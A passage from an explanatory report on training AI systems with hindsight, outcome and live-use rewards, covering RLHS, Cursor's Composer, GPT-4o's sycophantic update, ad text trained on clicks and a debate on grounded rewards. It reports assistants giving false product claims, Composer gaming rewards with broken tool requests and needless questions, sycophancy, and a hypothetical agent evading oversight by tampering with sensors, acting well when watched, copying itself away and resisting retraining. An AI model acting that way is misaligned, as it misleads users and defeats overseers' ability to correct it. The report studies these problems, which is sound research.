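where aₜ is the action at step t, r is the benefit at that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later benefits less weight. EU(s, z) is the average of U over everything that might happen when a person with state of mind z acts in world s. The two values are

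> foresight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)
>
> hindsight value = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w).

E means the average, b stands for the person's own beliefs about the world, and P is a *world model*, a system that uses the information w to predict what the world is like. z appears inside EU in both formulas because the conversation affects what the customer decides to buy. In the foresight value, z also determines what the customer expects to find in the box.

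To score a shopping trip, Liang and colleagues use a simple rule. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. If television B turns out not to have 8K, the possible scores are:

| Purchase | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A, for $1,860 | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B, for $1,010 | −1 |
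| C, for $1,438 | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

Suppose a world model, given only the product list, assigns B a 20% chance of having 8K. The hindsight value of buying B is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. Buying C scores 1 if B lacks 8K, but 0.70 if B has it, because C is then no longer the cheapest suitable television. The hindsight value of buying C is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94.

The foresight values don't distinguish the two replies, because a customer expects a score of 1 either way, from B after believing the false claim or from C after hearing the accurate reply. A customer comparing the two assistants might prefer the one that made the false claim, since it seems to have found an 8K television for $428 less. Under this scoring rule, B is the better purchase only if its chance of having 8K is above 87%, so a customer needs to know that the list doesn't give B's resolution.

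The hindsight value works only if w leaves out the assistant's claims. If the world model's prompt includes "television B has 8K", the model may simulate a delivery in which B has 8K, and the satisfied simulated customer will reward the false claim. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt. For the support company, the simulator should receive the fault and the repair that the customer tried, but not the assistant's promise that the repair would last.

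### How the training works

The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), has five steps in the shopping experiment:

1. A simulated customer talks to an assistant in each of two shops.
2. After each conversation, the customer buys one of three products or nothing.
3. The world model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product has the required feature.
4. The customer considers both conversations and their outcomes, and says which shop gave better service.
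5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of reply that the customer preferred.

Liang and colleagues used two standard methods for the last step. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF and uses a reward model, here trained on the customer's preferences. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a direct alignment method, which does not use a reward model.

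The comparison method leaves out step 3, so the customer chooses between the shops before learning what they have bought. Liang and colleagues call this RLHF, although the feedback for both methods came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each learned from 10,000 comparisons.

In most of the experiments, the customer learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*. This lets the assistant hide a better option. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with partial hindsight said that the $950 one was the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, for a score of 770 / 950 = 0.81, and could not discover the cheaper one. With *oracle hindsight*, the customer sees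 full information about every product, which would expose the omission, but real customers seldom get that much information.

The simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that if two assistants are compared on only N steps of consequences, the measured difference in utility can be wrong by at most

> γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefits in one step. Suppose a working program is worth between 0 and 1 to a support customer each day, and γ is 0.9. The possible error is about 3.1 after 10 days and 0.38 after 30 days, on a scale where the total can reach 10. This bound covers only the consequences that come after the cut-off. It assumes that the earlier ones are accurate, so it doesn't show that a poor simulator is safe.

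### Results with simulated and real customers

In the simulated shop, training on immediate ratings produced assistants that satisfied customers but left them worse off than if they had not used them. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with partial hindsight, and satisfaction is on a normalised scale.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
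| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen the worst assistant in the table. With immediate ratings, PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, possibly because PPO keeps producing new replies during training and so has more chances to find ones that the reward model overrates. The hindsight assistants did clearly better, but 0.18 is still modest when buying nothing scores 0 and the best purchase scores 1.

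Liang and colleagues, who published the work in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, report that hindsight also helped with restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Some of the effect carried over to a set of unrelated hallucination tests, where average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Immediate ratings did little harm on these tests, so the very low scores in the shop may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves elsewhere.

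For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and assigned 20 to each of ten shopping scenarios. Half the participants used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Both assistants were based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Participants had to find a product with a particular feature. They asked the assistant about the feature or the price, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and participants rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

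| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings don't distinguish the two assistants, since chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05 with about 100 people in each group. The other differences are large and statistically significant. On average, people using the first assistant would have done better by buying nothing. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only among people using the second assistant.

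This is good evidence that simulated hindsight can produce advice that real people are happier with later, at least in a simple shop. But the participants weren't spending their own money on something they wanted, and the typical session lasted about five minutes. The researchers also generated the assistants' replies in advance, so participants couldn't challenge a suspicious claim or ask an unexpected question. The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, a small sample of the things people ask about. The assistants were small models even by 2025 standards, and a more capable one might find ways to please the rater even in hindsight.

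The training feedback also came from a language model. To check it, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to judge each of ten pairs of conversations, and the model agreed with the majority every time. This result is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 75%. Comparing the model only with the majority also leaves out the people who disagreed, who may have had different needs.

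An assistant could still influence a hindsight rating by changing what the customer wants. The theory assumes that the customer's preferences are fixed, but an assistant could persuade someone that they never needed 8K. That customer might then be content with television B on delivery day and give the assistant a good rating.

### How inaccurate the simulator can be

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still help because its errors don't depend on the assistant's output, so training gives the assistant no incentive to manipulate them. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the 7-billion-parameter model that the assistant itself was based on. With PPO, true utility was 0.12 for the smaller simulator, 0.18 for the larger one, and −0.71 for immediate ratings. The smaller simulator kept about 93% of the larger one's improvement over immediate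 ratings.

This is plausible when the errors are random. Suppose one reply leads to a suitable purchase worth 1, another leads to an unsuitable purchase worth −1, and the simulator reports the wrong result a quarter of the time. The average simulated score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5 for the good reply and −0.5 for the bad one. The gap is half what it should be, so training needs more examples, but it still favors the good reply, as it would at any error rate below 50%.

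Errors that favour a particular kind of advice are more dangerous. Suppose the support company's simulator wrongly treats every restart as a permanent repair. Customers who restart their computers will then always appear satisfied on day 30, so training will make the assistant recommend more restarts. More training will make this worse, as it did with the imperfect reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Hiding the conversation from the simulator prevents reward hacking through the assistant's claims, but not through errors like this one.

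The experiment with the smaller simulator doesn't test for this, because the researchers changed the model's size and did not introduce a particular kind of error. A shop is also easy to simulate, since the product list usually shows whether a television has 8K, whereas a simulator can't tell from a support ticket whether a repair will last a month. Using the assistant's own model as the simulator adds another risk, because the two are likely to share misconceptions. If both models wrongly predict that a restart fixes a memory leak, hiding the conversation won't help. The company should at least use a frozen copy, so that training the assistant doesn't change the simulator.

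The company can check its simulator against real 30-day results from a sample of tickets. It should compare simulated and real results separately for each common kind of repair, because a simulator could be right 90% of the time overall and still be wrong about nearly every restart. It should repeat the comparison after training, when the assistant may be recommending repairs that were rare in the first sample. If the company can't check the simulator at all, it may do better to reward actions that an expert approves of, without waiting for results.

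### Training on forecasts that events have settled

Real events provide the outcomes in forecasting, so it doesn't need a simulator. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people trade contracts on questions like whether a central bank will cut interest rates by June. The price acts as the crowd's estimate of the probability, and the market eventually records what happened. A language model can give a probability for the same question, and the outcome then determines the model's score.

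A common way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*,

> (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. An immediate human rating can easily favour the confident forecast.

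In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained language models on about 100,000 true-or-false questions, 10,000 of them real and the rest synthetic. Each question came with news articles published before the prediction date. The best system, which combined seven training runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions and significantly outperformed much larger models. In simulated betting on Polymarket, it earned $52, a 10% return.

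That profit implies stakes of only about $520, and nobody placed the bets in a real market. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) notes that no system of this kind reliably beats the market, so it studies forecasts made without access to the market price. The same reinforcement learning that rewards the model's forecasts also trains it to search for evidence over several steps. After one pass through the training questions, an open model with 35 billion parameters beat every leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. Its lead was largest on the most uncertain questions. Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.5 by the time the paper appeared, so the result doesn't show that the trained model beats the best systems now available.

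*Future-as-Label* (2026) calls its version of the method Foresight Learning, although in this report's terms the reward is hindsight, since it depends on what actually happened. Earlier researchers used outcomes to select a model's best past forecasts, then trained the model to imitate them. Foresight Learning uses the outcome directly as the reward, so the model also learns from its bad forecasts.

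To avoid waiting for events, researchers train on questions whose answers are already known, but those answers can leak to the model. It may have read about the event in its original training data, or a search may return an article written afterwards. A page can also keep its old publication date after someone adds the result. Turtel and colleagues restricted the articles by date, and *Do Your Own Research* treats the timing of evidence as the main obstacle to adding search to the training.

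A small leak of answers can look like progress in forecasting. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 when it can't look up the answers, but finds the answer to one question in ten and scores 0 on those. Its average improves to 0.18, but that improvement won't carry over to questions about future events. Reinforcement learning can make the leak worse, because a search that finds the answer gets a better reward than one that finds good evidence. The model could learn to look for reports published after the event instead of weighing earlier ones. The safest test is to record its forecasts on questions that are still open and wait for the results.

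The support company could use the same method to train a forecaster on old tickets to predict, on the day of a conversation, whether the fault will return within 30 days. The forecaster would be trained on real outcomes that it cannot influence. But the assistant's replies affect what customers do, and so can influence the outcomes. Rewarding the assistant with the forecaster's predictions would therefore carry the same risk as training it on a surrogate index.

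## Training on signals from live use

The support company's customers respond to the assistant long before day 30. Some write back within minutes, some ask to speak to a person, and others leave. A *live signal* is a reward or metric computed from what users do with a deployed system. A company with enough users can train on live signals continuously, without paying raters or simulating customers.

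The training is a loop:

1. The company releases a version of the model and records how people respond to it.
2. It turns those responses into a reward for each thing the model did.
3. It updates the model to make well-rewarded actions more likely.
4. It tests the new version for regressions, meaning things the previous version did better.
5. If the new version passes, the company releases it and starts again.

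### Cursor's autocomplete and coding agent

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, first ran this loop on Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while someone is typing. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept a suggestion by pressing a key. As Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the reward had to teach the model when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a probability p of accepting a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is

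> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so the model learns to withhold weaker suggestions. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

The training rule moves the model's parameters in the direction of

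> the average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s),

where s is the situation, a is the action the model took, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to that action. The term ∇ log π is the parameter change that most increases this probability. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a reward of 0 has no effect.

The average has to cover actions that the current model takes, called *on-policy* data. After an update, the old data come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to get fresh data. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

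In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Cursor had trained it mainly in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer, whereas live use involves a real one. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks that earn more reward there. Training on live use also removes this problem.

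Each Composer cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, and updates all the model's parameters. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The short cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training harder and increase the chance of training a behaviour past the point where it helps.

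One of the test suites is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from sessions by Cursor's own engineers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor built it because public benchmark scores often tracked usefulness only loosely. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two public benchmarks, and has a much shorter problem description. The suite also scores code quality and how the agent interacts with people. This gives Cursor a check that doesn't depend on that day's users, though its engineers may not want the same things as its customers.

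Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without the starting rates, the number of users or a margin of error. Cassano declined to describe the reward, so outsiders can't tell how closely the first two measures match what Cursor trained on. If they match closely, the tests show that training increased the reward, but they are weaker evidence that the code improved. Some users may also have complained less because the answers came faster.

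### Two reward hacks and their repairs

To use a tool, such as a file reader, Composer has to write a request in the right format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which this request was invalid. Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for trying is

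> 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

A discarded attempt doesn't change the parameters, so it is equivalent to a reward of 0. Since 0 is better than the −0.4 expected from trying, training favours the broken request. Trying has an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success, so the broken request scores better on every task where p is below 50%.

In a larger invented example, Composer receives 60 easy tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, and 40 hard tasks, each with a 30% chance.

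| | Tries every task | Breaks the request on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 66 | 54 |
| Attempts left in the data | 100 | 60 |
| Success rate in the data | 66% | 90% |
| Total reward, broken requests discarded | 32 | 48 |
| Total reward, broken requests scored −1 | 32 | 8 |

The discarding rule raises the recorded success rate by 24 points, while users get 12 fewer solved tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken requests as negative examples. If each one scores −1, as in the last row, trying the task scores better on average whenever Composer has any chance of success.

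In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward meant this incentive never reversed, and that Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

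This hack was harder to fix because a question is sometimes the right response. Scoring every question −1 would teach Composer to guess what an ambiguous request means. Cursor hasn't published its new formula, but one solution would be to score a question by what happens after the user answers it. If the answer raises the chance of a successful edit from 30% to 80%, the question earns an average reward of 0.6. If the chance stays at 30%, the average is −0.4, the same as for editing straight away, and a small penalty for taking the user's time would make the question score lower.

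In both cases, Composer found an action with an effective reward of 0 when an honest attempt was worth less. Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing, but Cursor chose that value to match the point at which a suggestion becomes a nuisance. Developers should therefore work out the reward for every action, including refusals, errors and anything they drop from the data.

### Whether users catch reward hacks

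Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit every stage from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

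That condition is hard to meet, because feedback corrects the training only if a user notices the problem and complains in a way that lowers the reward.

| Behaviour | Does the user notice? | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | Usually, and quickly | Falls when the user removes the edit or complains |
| A broken tool request | Often, since the task fails | None while Cursor discarded these examples |
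| A needless question | Perhaps, as a minor annoyance | None, if the reward looks only at edits |
| Working code with a security flaw | Rarely | Rises, since the edit stays |
| A flattering answer | Yes, but many people like it | Rises |

Cursor's argument holds best for the first row. Monitoring, not a rise in complaints, exposed the excessive questions. Monitoring can also expose hacks in simulations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* reports that in simulated training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the command line, and the developers added rewards to discourage this. In training, the next version had to rebuild features that had been removed from existing software, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and used it to reconstruct a deleted function's signature. Automated monitoring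 tools helped the developers find the problem without involving users.

People who don't check the work weaken the live signal further. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits, 20 of them flawed, and users find and remove half of the flawed ones. Ninety edits stay in the code. Now consider two new versions:

- Version C makes only 16 flawed edits, and users still remove half of them.
- Version D makes 20 flawed edits, but the flaws are harder to spot, so users remove only eight.

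Both versions leave 92 edits in the code, an increase of 2.2%, close to the increase Cursor reported. Version C leaves eight flaws behind and version D leaves 12. A company can't tell which version it has from the share of edits kept, or from dissatisfied follow-ups if they arrive only when someone notices a flaw. The students who tested programs for Wen and colleagues had the same difficulty.

Programmers discussing Cursor's loop on Hacker News raised a similar objection, that it might favour suggestions close enough to correct that people don't bother to fix them. One suggested tracking the code for much longer, to see whether it passes review, is still running two months later, or causes incidents. That would catch more of version D's flaws, but many companies would object to the data collection.

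### OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. This behavior is called *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model may adapt its answers to evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers.

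OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

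A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. In this invented example, each answer has one score from the primary reward and another from predicted thumbs:

| | Primary | Thumbs | Total at 90% primary, 10% thumbs | Total at 70% primary, 30% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

In the last column, the primary reward is still higher for the candid answer, but it no longer has enough weight to decide the result. If several changes each shift the balance slightly, a developer who tests them one at a time may never see the reversal.

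Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the model on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

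The A/B test couldn't provide much independent evidence, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings tends to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

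This partly supports Cursor's argument, since within days wider use exposed a problem that the tests had missed. But people had to interpret the feedback, because the ratings had helped to cause the problem. An automated loop that released a new version whenever its ratings rose could have made the model even more sycophantic. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the problem reached a very large number of them in those few days.

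OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

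Measuring long-term satisfaction would expose advice that users come to regret, but users can stay satisfied for months with an assistant that always agrees with them. Developers can also ask the model to evaluate a bad plan and check whether it points out the flaw, a test that doesn't depend on whether the user enjoys the answer.

### Ad text trained on clicks

Clicks on advertisements are easier to collect than ratings because no one has to ask people for their opinions. Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool that writes alternative versions of their ad text and lets them choose which to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained the language model behind this tool on the *click-through rate*, the share of views that lead to a click.

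The researchers started with past ads in which the advertiser had tried several texts but kept the picture, title and audience the same. They paired the texts and labeled the one with the higher click-through rate as the better answer. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to predict the better text, and the researchers then used PPO to train the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. They added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and another for length because the ads otherwise tended to become too long.

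They tested the resulting model, AdLlama, for ten weeks in early 2024 by randomly giving 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate selected examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1%). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

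The test counted real clicks, so AdLlama had done more than learn to exploit the reward model. But advertisers with AdLlama created more ad versions, about 19.9 per advertiser compared with 16.8 for those without it. Meta's system tends to show the versions that perform best, so some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for conversions, such as purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. An invented example shows why. Suppose each model's ads receive 100,000 views, and one click in 20 leads to a purchase:

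| | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference | Typical difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,100 | 3,300 | 200 | about 80 |
| Purchases | 155 | 165 | 10 | about 18 |

The increase in clicks is distinguishable from random variation, but the same percentage increase in purchases would not be. Clicks can also rise without any more purchases, as with clickbait. If the share of clicks leading to a purchase fell from 5% to below 4.7%, the advertiser would sell less despite the extra clicks. The paper calls the higher click-through rate a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but it doesn't report purchases.

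Clicks also don't measure whether buyers were happy with the product or whether other users found the ads irritating. Jiang and colleagues mention that their reward also doesn't account for creativity, the advertiser's preferred tone or the variety of ads across the platform. Advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, which probably prevented some bad ones.

AdLlama trained on one fixed set of past results, whereas Composer's loop keeps collecting new ones. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a live loop, using click feedback from a large shopping platform. Its method gives a pair of texts more weight when the difference in click-through rate is larger and when that difference is more certain. Three clicks from 50 views and 3,000 clicks from 50,000 views both give a rate of 6%, but the larger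 sample is much better evidence. The weighting reduces the harm from noisy clicks, but it can't correct for clicks that don't lead to purchases, which may be just as common in a large sample.

### Delay and noise

Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, well within a five-hour cycle. But if Cursor released a new version every cycle, it would have released 144 more by the time a fault appeared on day 30. Waiting for that result would mean giving up the on-policy data that the loop depends on.

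A company can seldom get both fresh data and late outcomes in the same training run. Fixed sets of past data can include late outcomes because the old cases have had time to produce them. With enough purchase data, Meta could have trained on purchases instead of clicks. But other people or models wrote the texts in such datasets, so the data may not cover what the trained model starts to write.

Live data are also noisy because each real request produces only one attempt, and a failure could mean that the reply was poor or that the task was hard. In the Sequoia interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Composer, said that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, about five of 16 attempts will succeed, and training can favour whatever those five did differently.

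Cursor compensates with very large batches, but small changes are still hard to detect. Suppose users keep 80% of edits, and an update lowers this to 79.9%. Distinguishing that drop from chance would take about 1.3 million edits from each version. A regression test between two consecutive releases could easily miss it, but 144 such drops in a month would add up to more than 14 percentage points. Cursor could guard against this by also comparing each new version with one from several weeks earlier.

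### Missing responses

Most users don't rate answers, and those who do aren't a random sample. Suppose an assistant has 900 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down, the company receives 18 positive and 10 negative ratings, which is 64% approval even though 90% of users are satisfied.

That error would be harmless if it stayed the same from version to version, but training can change who responds. If a new version is so tedious that only 5% of dissatisfied users bother to rate it, approval rises to 78% without anyone becoming more satisfied. Composer's discarded tool requests caused the same kind of error, because the model's behavior removed failures from the data.

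People who stop using the product disappear from the data too. Cassano said that users will abandon a bad model and give it no feedback, so Cursor has to make a model good in simulation before training it live. The users who remain may also be unusually tolerant or have simpler problems. The support company should therefore count users leaving as one of its results.

### Credit for long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone judges its work. Deciding which steps deserve the reward is called *credit assignment*. If Composer completes a task with 300 tool requests, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, a single reward of +1 at the end reinforces the bad request along with the 299 good ones.

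Training can still average out such mistakes over many tasks, but slowly. If a bad request lowers the chance of success from 70% to 69%, detecting its effect would take about 17,000 tasks with the mistake and as many without it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding agent, also lists coarse credit assignment, sparse rewards and unstable feedback among the main difficulties of training on long tasks.

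In training Composer 2.5, Cursor corrects particular steps. For example, when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the developers insert a short hint at that point in the recorded session, listing the available tools. With the hint, the model gives a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, for that step only. It also keeps the reward for the whole task.

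This works for mistakes a developer can recognise from the session, but not for a design decision at step 40 that looks reasonable and causes a failure three weeks later, because nobody yet knows where to put the hint.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work for hours between messages, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The feedback will be clearer only if the user examines the result. Someone who receives a few thousand lines of code may run the program once, see that it works, and keep everything.

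## When the system influences the people or instruments that report the outcome

A programmer who runs Composer's code finds out whether it works, while a rater who only reads it has to guess. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that future AI systems should learn mainly from observed results, such as what happens when the code runs. Their critics reply that a system can also raise its reward by influencing the people or instruments that report the result.

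### The case for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, use the term *human prejudgement* for feedback that experts give before seeing an action's outcome. They think a system trained on such feedback can't discover strategies that its raters underestimate. A system trained on expert answers from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in religious terms, and could have corrected this only by interacting with the world.

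"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes *grounded rewards*, which come from signals in the system's environment. A language tutor's reward could depend on exam results, and a materials scientist's on the measured strength of a new material. People can also supply grounded rewards through hindsight feedback, such as reporting whether a cake was tasty or a headache went away.

Mathematics is their best example. The program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated another 100 million using software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, few outcomes can be measured with an instrument as reliable as a proof checker, which rejects invalid arguments even if they sound convincing.

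A single signal such as exam results can't direct a general-purpose assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's goal determine which signals count. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simplified reward might be

> w₁ × steps taken + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate.

The assistant learns to raise this total, while a second learning process adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ according to how satisfied the user says they are. If the assistant recommends so much walking that the user is exhausted, w₁ should fall. Silver and Sutton call this *bi-level optimisation*, and hope that a little human feedback can guide a large amount of learning from the environment.

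Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit, because people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, a system told to make paperclips would change course when people became concerned, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that systems acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

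### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that this kind of learning could produce very capable systems, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to control them. He works on this problem and says he has no good plan either.

Byrnes argues that a system could raise any of the proposed signals without helping the user. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their sleep, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the system could pressure the user to report being more satisfied. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this, because any positive w₁ in the fitness formula rewards shaking the step counter as much as walking. Byrnes compares the possible reward functions to a snake pit, where a sophisticated method of choosing doesn't help if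 every option is dangerous.

Byrnes's second argument is that developers won't always be able to correct a system by changing its reward. Currently they train a system, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update is an example of this working. Byrnes expects it to keep working for a while, and to make developers a lot of money. But a system that plans well enough will treat the possibility of being switched off or retrained as one more obstacle. It might behave well while people are watching and copy itself somewhere they can't reach, and by then it would be too late to change the reward.

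Earlier failures might provide little warning, because developers would fix each one they saw and conclude that they had solved the problem. Byrnes makes this prediction about future agents that learn nearly everything through reinforcement, not about the language models of 2025, which he thought inherited most of their behaviour from human text.

A commenter on the post suggested that reward hacking might hold back capabilities as well. An AI rewarded for writing impressive research papers could learn to write papers that look good but are wrong, and never become a capable researcher. Developers would then have to solve much of the reward hacking problem before they could build anything very dangerous.

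Byrnes replied that a reward button could avoid this if a person pressed it only after confirming that a project succeeded. Someone who asks an AI to earn $1 billion can check their bank account, wait, and then press the button. The AI would learn to make money without caring about its owner, and the arrangement would last until the AI could seize the button. The commenter objected that waiting for people to check results would lose most of the value of automation. Byrnes answered that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

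They disagreed more deeply about work that is hard to check. The commenter thought that in many fields, possibly including AI safety research, verifying a solution is much easier than finding one. Byrnes thought a button would fail in AI safety research, because experts have disagreed for years about which safety arguments are correct, and a system could earn its reward by being convincing.

Researchers can test the first argument by training current models on people's reactions and checking how the models obtain those reactions, but nobody can yet test whether correction will stop working with much more capable agents.

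### Models trained to win over an audience

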